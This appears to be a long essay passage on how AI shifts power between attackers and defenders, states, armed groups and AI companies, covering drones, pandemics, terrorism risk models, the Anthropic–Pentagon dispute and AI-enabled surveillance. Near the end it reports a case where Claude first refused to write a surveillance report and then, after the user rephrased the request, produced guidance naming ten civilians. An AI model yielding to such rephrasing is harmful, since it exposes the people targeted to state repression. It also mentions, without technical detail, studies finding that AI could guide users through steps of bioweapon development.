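In Ukraine, drones have helped whoever is defending the front line, but away from the front they have helped attackers reach cities, power stations and airfields. A Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, which would buy 80 attack drones at $50,000 each. A country that relies on such missiles can run out of money or interceptors even if it shoots down every drone. Ukraine has therefore built cheap drones that chase down other drones, and better AI guidance could help these interceptors as much as it helps attack drones.

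Disease is harder to defend against. An attacker needs to release a contagious virus successfully only once, and it then spreads by itself to people nobody targeted. In the Covid-19 pandemic, little of the wait for a vaccine was spent designing it. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days. No fully tested vaccine was authorised until December, by which time well over a million people had died. An AI that could design a vaccine instantly would have saved about two days out of roughly eleven months. The wait for a vaccine resembles the patch gap, but vaccines, unlike software patches, cannot be sent over the internet.

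AI could still shorten testing and manufacturing, and attackers also have slow physical work to do. Some defences, such as cleaner indoor air, good masks and systems that detect unfamiliar diseases early, work against many germs. These come closest to closing every gap, because a country can put them in place before it knows what the next disease will be. Most countries have not paid for them on a large scale.

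How much AI helps attackers with persuasion depends on whether they want to fool one person or a whole country. A criminal who imitates a voice to steal money needs only one victim in thousands. Banks can reduce this danger with stronger identity checks, and AI can help to spot suspicious payments. A propagandist trying to change an election can use AI to write a million messages, but so can everyone else, and voters have no more time to read them. More effort on both sides may therefore cancel out, or people may stop believing anything they can't check.

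It is also unclear who counts as the defender. A government that uses AI to find and remove foreign propaganda can use the same system to silence its critics. Its citizens then face something like the security dilemma, because they can't easily tell whether the system is meant to protect them from foreign interference or to suppress them.

### Who can afford to defend?

Much of this defence requires money, skilled staff and cooperation with others, so the same AI can make one organisation safer and another less safe. In the 100-flaw example, suppose attackers find half of all flaws. A large company that repairs 90% of the flaws in its software leaves an average of 5 that attackers can exploit, while a small one that repairs only 10% leaves 45. If AI raises the share attackers find from 10% to 50% and the small company still repairs only 10%, the number they can exploit rises from 9 to 45.

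The effect is visible among makers of web browsers. *271 that's the number they're telling you*, a blog post, says that the small teams behind browsers based on Firefox's code, such as LibreWolf and Waterfox, did not get the early access to AI that Mozilla had. They have to wait for Mozilla's fixes and then find time to add them, sometimes with only one person working at weekends. Many of their users chose these browsers because they care about privacy and security.

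Open-weight models could narrow this difference, since a small team can use them without anyone's permission. Lambert sees open models as providing balance for similar reasons. But a model that finds 500 flaws is of limited use to someone who has time to repair ten. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, a developer's essay, argues that AI can now both find and repair flaws faster than people can, and that the remaining difficulty is getting the repairs to everyone who needs them. Much of that work falls on hospitals, town councils and small firms, many of which run old machines they can't easily switch off.

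Physical equipment can be just as exposed. Whitehouse notes that a cyberattack hit refrigeration units at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026. A supermarket chain has limited expertise in the software that runs its refrigerators, and probably depends on the manufacturer for repairs.

The same inequality exists between states. Rich countries can buy layered air defences, and they can order vaccines in advance, as they did during the Covid pandemic, while poorer countries wait. Some governments can reduce this disadvantage by pooling their resources. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. A weak state can also ask a powerful one for protection, but it then depends on a protector that may want something in return or withdraw its help.

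Strong defenders often depend on weak ones, so they have an interest in helping them. Cimpanu reports that in October a criminal group broke into one supplier of computer services and through it reached more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies. Even a port with excellent security could have been among the victims, whether or not the criminals used AI.

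## Which non-state actors gain power from AI?

Among non-state actors, the companies that build AI gain the most power from it. Armed and criminal groups that control territory may gain some too, though so far cheap drones have helped them more than AI has. AI could enable individuals and small cells to do enormous harm, but they can rarely use that harm to gain control over anything. This difference matters for step 3 of the argument, that actors with no authority above them compete for power. Competing for power means keeping what one wins, which people who only want to do damage don't need to do.

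### Individuals and small cells

In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon ranks large-scale subversion and wider access to weapons of mass killing as greater dangers than a state with better AI conquering its rivals. If AGI enabled people everywhere to design and release deadly, infectious germs, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. He worries slightly less about governments, because they have to fear retaliation and their germs might infect their own people.

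The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this fear in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Bostrom considers it luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

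Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, the police can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, and states have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

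The reasoning depends on large numbers. Suppose a million people are capable of a certain attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the one-in-a-million chance applies to each year, the chance of getting through ten years without an attempt is only about 1 in 22,000.

The harm one attack can do depends on the weapon. The loss of a single city would not meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. Nuclear bombs that were easy to make would threaten civilisation because hundreds of people would probably use them, whereas a contagious disease might need only one release. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. He thinks most cities might survive if the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, but if it is a germ that can kill billions from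 one release, he expects some group to destroy civilisation within a few years.

Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure, and people who can carry out an attack are not a random sample of humanity. Those who can work with dangerous germs today have mostly spent years in laboratories, among colleagues who might notice if something was wrong. This safeguard is imperfect, as the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. AI could weaken it further by giving the same ability to people without training or colleagues.

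### Why most plots fail

The 63% is the chance of an attempt, and many attempts fail. Bostrom names the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda as groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Aum had its own laboratories, trained scientists and plenty of money. In 1993 its members sprayed what they hoped was deadly anthrax over part of Tokyo, and nobody is known to have died. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people, which was far short of mass destruction.

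The table keeps the one-in-a-million chance of an attempt and adds a chance that the attempt works. Each figure is the chance of at least one successful attack:

| Capable people | Every attempt succeeds | 1 in 10 succeeds | 1 in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

An obstacle that stops nine attempts in ten cancels out a tenfold increase in the number of capable people. AI could make things worse by making more people capable and by helping each of them succeed.

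*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) points out that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, because an attacker still has to obtain materials, build a device and get it to the target undetected. AI is more useful than a manual because it can answer questions and adapt its advice when something goes wrong. A human mentor can do this too, but may be an informer.

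Much of the danger to a plotter comes from other people, as the case of Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist, illustrates. He went to Ukraine in 2015 and offered a soldier €16,000 for rifles, rocket launchers and 125 kilograms of TNT. The soldier told the security service, which let the sale go ahead and arrested Moutaux at the Polish border in 2016. He had planned 15 attacks. An AI model could have helped him choose targets in private, but he would still have needed somebody to supply the explosives.

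Several attackers used AI for planning in 2025, including the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Kempkey and colleagues found little evidence that AI made the attacks more effective. They also cite a September 2025 review of publicly known cases, which found none where generative AI had given terrorists an ability that was hard to get elsewhere. These findings are useful evidence about the models of that time, but the models of late 2026 are much more capable.

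The evidence on biological weapons is less reassuring. A RAND study from January 2024 found that access to AI made no statistically significant difference to how well people planned a biological attack. In December 2025, another RAND study concluded that newer models could successfully guide users through technical steps in developing such weapons. Better models are an obvious possible reason for the different findings, but the studies also used different methods and measured different things, so they don't prove that the danger grew.

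AI systems can now also do some of the practical work. They have designed chemical experiments and run them on robotic lab equipment. But they can't yet get around suppliers' checks on buyers of dangerous chemicals, or carry a device into a guarded building.

Fearon thinks an important obstacle for non-state groups has been that making and delivering a chemical or biological agent on an industrial scale is difficult and easier for others to detect. A highly contagious germ would remove much of that obstacle because infected people would spread it, though experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic germ. The long record of failed plots is therefore good evidence about nuclear bombs, nerve gas and anthrax, but weaker evidence about contagious diseases.

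### Subversion without control

Fearon's other main concern is subversion, by which he means influence campaigns that spread distrust and make it harder for a society to act together. He considers it fanciful that AI could quickly persuade a large majority of people of whatever its owner wanted. He thinks it more likely that rival campaigns would leave people divided and unwilling to believe anyone. This could also make it harder to agree on what to do about AI.

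Fearon himself says social media and changes in the press are already having this effect without much help from AI, so it is hard to tell how much AI would add. Subversion is also a poor way for a small group to gain power, because a propagandist who persuades millions of people to trust nobody can't then get them to follow instructions. Foreign governments may benefit more, because they gain whenever a rival is too divided to act.

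### Armed and criminal groups

Unlike a lone attacker, a group with members, money and territory can tax a road, run a town or drive out the police, and sometimes such a group takes over a whole country. In December 2024 the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew the Syrian government. Ukraine had reportedly sent it about 150 first-person-view drones and 20 experienced operators, but according to the same reports this help played only a modest part. The group had been making its own drones since 2019.

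Cheap technology has strengthened such groups before. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, the American security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. In the closed revolution of the 20th century, governments could restrict nuclear weapons and radar because these were expensive, difficult and secret. In an open revolution, hobbyists and businesses develop a technology and anybody can buy it. Cronin's earlier example of an open revolution is the late 19th century, when Alfred Nobel's dynamite helped give rise to modern terrorism.

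Dynamite was meant for construction, but it suited attackers because it was powerful and easy to carry. In 1881 the revolutionary group People's Will used it to kill Tsar Alexander II of Russia. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes 2020), a review of Cronin's book on the subject, reports that Cronin counted 1,291 bombings, the vast majority of them within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. The distance may not prove that supply was the cause, because factories tend to be near cities, where many radicals lived. But regulation reduced bombings in Europe, while they continued in the United States, which failed to regulate.

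The comparison between explosives and AI is useful but incomplete, because a government could license explosives factories but can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It can still control some of the explosives, chemicals and drone parts that an attacker would need to act on the model's advice.

Cronin's other example is the AK-47 rifle. It was cheap, simple and reliable, and factories in the Soviet bloc, Egypt and China made it in such numbers that guerrillas worldwide could get it. A small unit armed with it could at least match government soldiers in a close fight. People's Will killed a tsar, but his son succeeded him and ruled more harshly. Rifles were more useful for taking power, because insurgents could also use them to hold the ground they had won.

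Cronin argues that armed groups can now mobilise people, strike at a distance and combine complex systems, all of which once required a national army. That is true on a small scale. Hammes recounts that in 2017 Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours and almost stopped the Iraqi army from moving. Yet it lost most of its remaining territory in Iraq and Syria that year to enemies with far more soldiers, aircraft and money.

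Mexican cartels have adopted drones quickly. They carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. The figures don't measure how much harm the attacks did or how much stronger the cartels became. If two rival cartels both buy drones, neither may gain ground on the other, although the people living between them are worse off.

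AI doesn't explain this growth. Kempkey and colleagues note that cartels and other armed groups have so far picked up human skill from war zones, not AI. People linked to cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly drones, but those reports date from 2025, after the attacks had already multiplied.

AI could still spread through war zones. An open-weight model gives a group software, but fighters who have used such software in battle also know how to avoid jamming and what to do when the software fails. Some Ukrainian units already use AI that lets one operator choose a target while a group of drones coordinates the strike. A veteran could take this knowledge to a cartel or an insurgency, as earlier veterans did with their drone-flying skills.

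### How much more dangerous could they become?

Kempkey and colleagues test the common assumption that wars between great powers matter much more as a source of catastrophe than other wars. They hypothesize that these other wars might make a great-power war more likely, increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, or increase the expected harm from losing control of advanced AI. They conclude that the evidence for the first two hypotheses is strong enough to cast doubt on the assumption. They call the third the most speculative and recommend more research on it.

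For terrorism, they use a simple model:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Suppose groups attempt ten catastrophic attacks a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people. The expected harm is 500 deaths a year. If practical skills from a war zone raise the success rate to 10%, expected deaths double to 1,000 a year, even though groups are no more eager to attack.

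The table shows how likely they think each factor is to increase as AI advances. On their scale, which comes from British intelligence, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, "likely" 55 to 75% and "highly likely" 80 to 90%.

| How groups could become more dangerous | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
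| AI help with planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

Coordination is the least certain way for groups to gain power from AI, because nobody has yet observed AI enabling groups to work together in ways they couldn't before. AI could do some of the routine work of building a network of allied groups, like the one Iran spent four decades training, arming and paying across the Middle East. But a group also has to trust its partners not to betray it, and AI may do little to build that trust.

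These percentages describe how likely a change is, not how large it would be. The table is compatible with all three factors rising by 5%, which would raise expected harm by about 16%, and with all three doubling, which would make it eight times as high. The judgements also assume that armed groups will get AI capable enough to matter, and the model leaves out how the different routes might reinforce one another or overlap. The model is more useful for identifying which factors deserve attention than for predicting the number of deaths.

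Armed groups that govern people depend on the local population for recruits, money and legitimacy, and indiscriminate killing could turn that population against them. The groups best able to compete for power may therefore be less likely to release a plague than small cells with no community support to lose.

### AI companies

Unlike the other non-state actors, AI companies control something that powerful governments badly want. The political analyst Ian Bremmer uses the word *technopolar* for a world where large technology companies rival states as centres of power. He writes that these companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space. For example, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, while he was still in office.

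Adam Segal takes a similar view of AI companies in *The AI Balance of Power* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Governments paid for much of the early work on nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, but private companies now lead in AI. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the private figure covers more than research and the public one excludes defence. The companies also understand their models better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could surprise governments.

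Segal suggests that companies could also cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. The smaller a company's lead over the open-weight models a country could use instead, the weaker this threat is. In the June 2026 cutoff, however, the company was obeying an order from the American government.

A company may also be more exposed to its own government than to any foreign one, because its own government can reach its offices, staff, bank accounts and usually many of its data centres. In 2020 the Chinese authorities stopped the enormous share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators. China's policy is also to move civilian technology such as AI quickly into its armed forces, so its AI companies are probably less free to refuse military work than American ones.

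### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The best recent test of an AI company's power against a strong state is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use the company's Claude model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let the department use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

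The government first threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. According to the law firm Willkie's briefing *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the act could in theory have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's terms. Instead, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, using two different laws. President Trump banned the whole government from using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

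The government still wanted the company's technology. In May it defended the designation in court while trying to find a way to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on Anthropic because the company might withdraw its service at any time. This fear is evidence of the company's power, since the Pentagon would have little reason to worry about losing a supplier it could easily replace.

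Each side has won in court. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought was inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its software.

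On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's argument that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. The ruling kept Anthropic out of military contracts.

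On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's (2026) summary of the litigation, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

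The government has a serious case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. He objects to a company supplying an essential military system while keeping control over how the armed forces may lawfully use it. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI, but not a company's directors. However, the law may allow uses that turn out to be dangerous, and Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

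The dispute only partly fits the technopolar thesis. Anthropic resisted the world's most powerful military for months without giving up its two conditions. Few suppliers could have done this, and Anthropic could partly because it had many other customers. The designation didn't stop its share sale in November 2026, which the Associated Press reported as the largest on record. But the company could not force the Pentagon to accept its terms, and its main recourse was a lawsuit. Step 3 doesn't yet apply to American AI companies and their own government, because both sides argued before judges with authority over them, and actors in anarchy have no such court.

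### Who could keep what they win?

Companies have competed with states more directly in the past. By 1803 Britain's East India Company had an army of about 260,000, and it later ruled most of India. It could do this because it collected taxes and commanded troops far from any government able to restrain it. But the British government tightened its control over the company and took its territories in 1858, after a large rebellion.

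An AI company has no army, and its wealth depends on courts that enforce its contracts and police who guard its property. It can compete for influence over how governments use AI, and perhaps dictate terms to a weak state that has no other supplier. To compete with a strong state for control, it would need machines that could do the work of soldiers, or allies inside the government willing to help it seize power.

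Even without AI, armed groups can compete for territory where the state is weak. AI would help them most if it let a few thousand fighters do the work of many more, both in battle and in governing captured territory. It would help them less if the government they were fighting had the same AI and more of every other resource.

A small cell with a deadly germ could change the balance of power without gaining any power itself, because it could cripple a government and leave others to take advantage. The cell would struggle to use the germ for extortion, because groups in hiding are hard to bargain with.

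## What happens to order inside countries?

Widespread AI probably won't destroy order in countries whose governments work well, because those governments can use it too. Step 5 of the argument, that the state loses its hold on companies, armed groups and individuals, is more convincing for states that are already weak. In stronger states, the greater danger may be the government, or a few people inside it, using AI to gain too much control.

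### What order rests on

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force inside its borders. Anyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. A gang that openly taxes shopkeepers and settles their disputes breaks this monopoly, at least in the streets it controls. A licensed security guard doesn't, and neither does a mugger, because nobody thinks the mugger has a right to the money.

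Police and courts cost money, so a state also has to collect taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) note in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* that tax revenue is close to 50% of national income in western and northern Europe, but less than 10% in many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Part of the difference comes from people's willingness to pay, which may depend on whether they see the state as legitimate and efficient.

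Most people pay their taxes because employers report their wages, because they think it is right, or because they expect something in return. Fear of punishment can't explain why they pay. Suppose someone owes $10,000 and would have to pay $20,000 if the tax office discovered the evasion. Evasion would save money on average unless the office caught at least half of all evaders, and few tax offices check anywhere near that many people.

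Protection is a large part of what citizens expect from the state. If they stop believing that the police can protect them, those who can afford guards will hire them and may resent paying for police as well. The state then has less money for protection, which gives more people a reason to stop relying on the state.

### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty survives only where the state and society are roughly equal in strength. A state that is too weak can't keep order or protect anyone's rights, and nobody can stop one that is too strong from violating those rights.

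Their 2022 paper models this. The elite that runs the state invests in officials, police and tax collection, while citizens invest in their ability to organise. The two sides then compete for power, and the winner decides how to use the country's resources. Each side can add strength more easily once it has passed a certain threshold, so a small early advantage can grow into a large one.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model has three long-run outcomes. A dominant elite produces a despotic state, as in early modern Prussia. A dominant society produces a weak state, as in Montenegro, where clans prevented a central government from developing much power. When elite and society are evenly matched, they produce an inclusive state, as in Switzerland. The inclusive state develops the most capacity because competition keeps both sides investing, whereas a ruler without opponents has less reason to invest.

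Three European countries can illustrate a theory like this but can't prove it. We also can't use the model to predict how large a change AI would bring, or which side would gain more from it.

### From x-ray glasses to gated cities

Samuel Hammond applied the narrow corridor to AI in his *AI and Leviathan* essays for the Foundation for American Innovation. In the first, he asks readers to imagine that everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. Homes and changing rooms would no longer give people privacy, even if nobody broke in. AI has a similar effect because it finds information that people didn't know they were giving away. For instance, it can identify people by how they walk or work out what they are typing from the sound of the keys.

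Hammond describes three ways to respond. People could get used to less privacy, they could build better walls, or the government could ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear. A voluntary agreement not to use them would fail, because each person gains from owning a pair even if everyone would prefer a world without them.

A few abusers can determine the rules for everybody. Fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy, but many shared places ban peanuts. Similarly, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, and every air passenger has gone through stricter checks since. Hammond thinks the country overreacted, and cites an estimate that fear of flying caused about 1,600 extra road deaths over the next 12 months. An overreaction would support his argument, since it suggests that frightened societies accept controls out of proportion to the risk.

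If AI enables a few people to do serious harm almost anywhere, shops, schools and parks may start screening people as airports do. If the state does this screening everywhere, the result is pervasive surveillance. If the state is too slow, private organisations take over and offer safety to those who accept their rules.

Hammond expects the slow state in America. The US Constitution stops the government from forcing people to incriminate themselves, but landlords and employers can often make monitoring a condition of entry. Private firms also adopt AI faster than the government. In his scenario for the Foundation for American Innovation, AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and disputes move to private arbitrators. Neighbourhoods buy their own drones and face recognition. In the scenario, every country after 2040 is a police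 state or Gulf-style monarchy, a failed state, or an open society with a strong digital government like Estonia's. Strong states conquer their failed neighbours.

Hammond's precedent for fragmentation is the taxi trade. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, as passengers switched to companies such as Uber that check drivers through ratings. But the city still licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 it limited the number of cars and set minimum pay. Airports support his case even less, because private companies screened American passengers before the 2001 attacks and a new federal agency took over afterwards. A shock can therefore make the state larger, and fragmentation seems to require a government that fails to respond for many years. Hammond's scenario assumes this failure, with the US government changing little or not at all.

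### Did printing cause the English Civil War?

Hammond also compares AI to the printing press. Printing was about two centuries old when the English Civil War began in 1642, but he argues that the war came just as the number of printed works was starting to rise sharply. Cheap print helped religious dissenters find one another and organise against the Church, while Parliament was challenging the king. The disputes escalated until Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649.

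The order of events weakens the comparison. Hammond dates the near-collapse of press controls to 1643, but they had collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the royal court that enforced them. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643. The king's authority was already failing before the number of pamphlets surged. He had ruled without Parliament for eleven years and had to recall it in 1640 to pay for fighting a rebellion in Scotland. The pamphlets probably made compromise harder, but a political crisis had first removed the controls on them.

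Hammond concedes that printing ultimately helped to consolidate the modern nation-state, since governments could use print as well as their critics could. Parliament paid for the war partly with a new tax on goods, the excise, which later became a major source of revenue for the British state. If AI follows the same course, the disorder would be temporary and states would emerge stronger. People would still suffer during the disorder, however, and a single war is weak evidence about a very different technology.

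### Despotic and absent Leviathans

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) develops Hammond's argument and names the two dangers after Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Under a *despotic Leviathan*, AGI gives the state so much power to watch and control people that they can no longer resist it. Under an *absent Leviathan*, individuals and private groups adopt AGI faster than the government does, and the state loses the authority and ability to govern.

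They name three channels through which AGI could push a country either way:

- **Officials' decisions.** Many laws work tolerably well only because officials use judgement. In 2022 an American regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, a habit it had learned from human drivers. Police often overlook this when the road is empty. AI could enforce every such rule against everyone.
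- **The structure of government.** A few large AI systems could replace agencies full of officials. This might make government faster and fairer, but without deliberate safeguards very few people would control it.
- **Democratic input.** An AI "digital twin" that imitates a citizen's views could vote or comment on policies that the citizen has no time to study. Governments would hear from more people, but anyone who manipulated the twins could distort what they heard.

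These three channels explain the despotic Leviathan better than the absent one, because they concern what happens when a government adopts AI. The absent Leviathan arises mainly when a government fails to adopt it.

Bullock and colleagues also expect a "legibility arms race". The political scientist James Scott used *legibility* to mean how easily a state can see and measure what happens in society. A government can't tax income it doesn't know about. AI can search bank records for hidden income, but it can also hide income by designing complicated company structures and inventing false identities. Digital payments have already made trade easier to track and helped to suppress black markets in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies have created new ways to launder money.

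### When a state collapses

If a state did lose control, the people it once governed could face the same security dilemma as states. Barry Posen's *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict* (1993) calls this situation "emerging anarchy". Posen was describing the break-up of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, where ethnic and religious groups suddenly had to provide their own protection.

Such groups often have little more than rifles, so their military strength depends heavily on how united their members are. A group that unites more closely to defend itself therefore looks more dangerous to its neighbours. Each group judges the others by how they behaved the last time nobody restrained them, and relies on stories that politicians have strong reasons to exaggerate.

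Geography can make attack seem necessary. Many Serbs in Croatia lived in pockets surrounded by Croats, and Serbia could rescue them only by attacking. Groups also build new states and armies at different speeds, so a group that is temporarily ahead has a reason to fight early. Small violent bands add to the danger because they can drive unarmed people from their homes, and their leaders can deny responsibility.

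In 1990 Croatia's government reclassified its Serb citizens as a minority and asked them to swear loyalty. Serbs in one region held a referendum on autonomy and guarded it with armed roadblocks. By October the Yugoslav army was seizing heavy weapons stored in Croatia, and the Croats hurried to arm themselves. Each side could describe its own measures as defensive, and war followed in 1991.

AI could intensify several of these pressures. A convincing fake video of a massacre might persuade a group within hours that its worst fears were true, and drones would make small bands more destructive. But Posen explains what happens after a central government fails, not why it fails. In Somalia, for example, Siad Barre's government had attacked parts of the population before it fell in 1991. The theory gives good reason to fear the consequences of step 5, but it doesn't show that AI would cause the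 state to collapse.

Posen's predictions about Ukraine have a mixed record. He thought war between Russia and Ukraine was less likely than war in Yugoslavia, partly because Russia and Ukraine both had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil, and he warned that removing Ukraine's could be dangerous. Ukraine gave them up by 1996, and Russia attacked it in 2014 and again in 2022. His warning looks wise, but Russia was a functioning state, so these wars are better evidence about deterrence than about what happens after a state collapses.

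### Governments use AI too

Governments are already using AI to strengthen functions that order depends on, such as tax collection. Bullock and colleagues describe how America's tax agency automated some audits of low-income workers, partly because their returns were simple enough for old software. More capable AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich. That would counter the AI accountants in Hammond's scenario, provided the agency adopts AI as quickly as taxpayers do.

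A government can also have good AI and fail to use it. In one field trial, a model picked out fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist. But the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up the model's warnings, a problem that a better model would not have solved.

*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the average score for digital repression across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Scores rose in China and Russia, but also in countries that had scored low, such as the United States and Italy. AI lets security forces search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than people could. As running AI gets cheaper, poorer governments can afford this too.

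Feldstein and Joshi have no doubt that AI is a big factor in the rise. That is plausible, but the scores also cover internet shutdowns, censorship and disinformation, which governments can carry out without AI. The scores can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

Individual cases provide more direct evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic described how state-linked organisations, their contractors and commercial spyware companies had used its Claude model for surveillance between January and July. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) analysed the cases in which governments pursued critics abroad. They think AI can replace some of the linguists, intelligence analysts and programmers this work used to require, according to a summary by the anoni.net community, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026) ("Cases of generative AI in transnational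 repression and AI companies' response").

In one domestic case, Claude at first refused to write a surveillance report, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten civilians. In another, the user built a surveillance system that ran entirely on local models, so Anthropic could close the account but couldn't shut down the system. The analysis found no proof that any of the surveillance abroad led to a physical attack, and it covers only activity that one company detected.

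AI also has limits as an instrument of control. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes an "autocrat's calibration dilemma". An autocrat who uses AI to predict who is dangerous has to choose how suspicious someone must look before the system flags them. If the threshold is low, the state will harass innocent people and may cause a backlash, but if it is high, the system will miss real opponents.

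The problem is severe because plotters are rare. Suppose that 10,000 of a country's 100 million adults are planning to overthrow the government. A system that flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else would flag 9,900 plotters and about a million innocent people. A stricter setting might flag only 0.01% of innocent people, or about 10,000, but catch only 70% of the plotters, missing 3,000.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better engineering can't remove this dilemma, which is true as long as prediction is imperfect. But better AI can reduce both kinds of error, and a ruler who doesn't mind punishing innocent people can set the threshold very low. Their main example is China's sudden retreat from its strict Covid rules after protests in late 2022. The retreat shows that broad controls can provoke a backlash, but those controls were much more than an AI system for predicting dissent.

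Activists also gain from technology. Feldstein and Joshi say new ways of communicating and exposing corruption helped voters in Hungary remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones forced their leaders from office. Phones and social media mattered more than AI in these examples. The examples are also poor evidence of anarchy, since interim governments soon took over in Nepal and Bangladesh.

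In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation argues that dissidents need open-weight models because a government may demand records from companies that run closed ones. Activists can use a local model to help plan a protest in private, although Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants they need. The same privacy also helps the police. One example is the surveillance system that Anthropic couldn't switch off.

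### What if only a few people have it?

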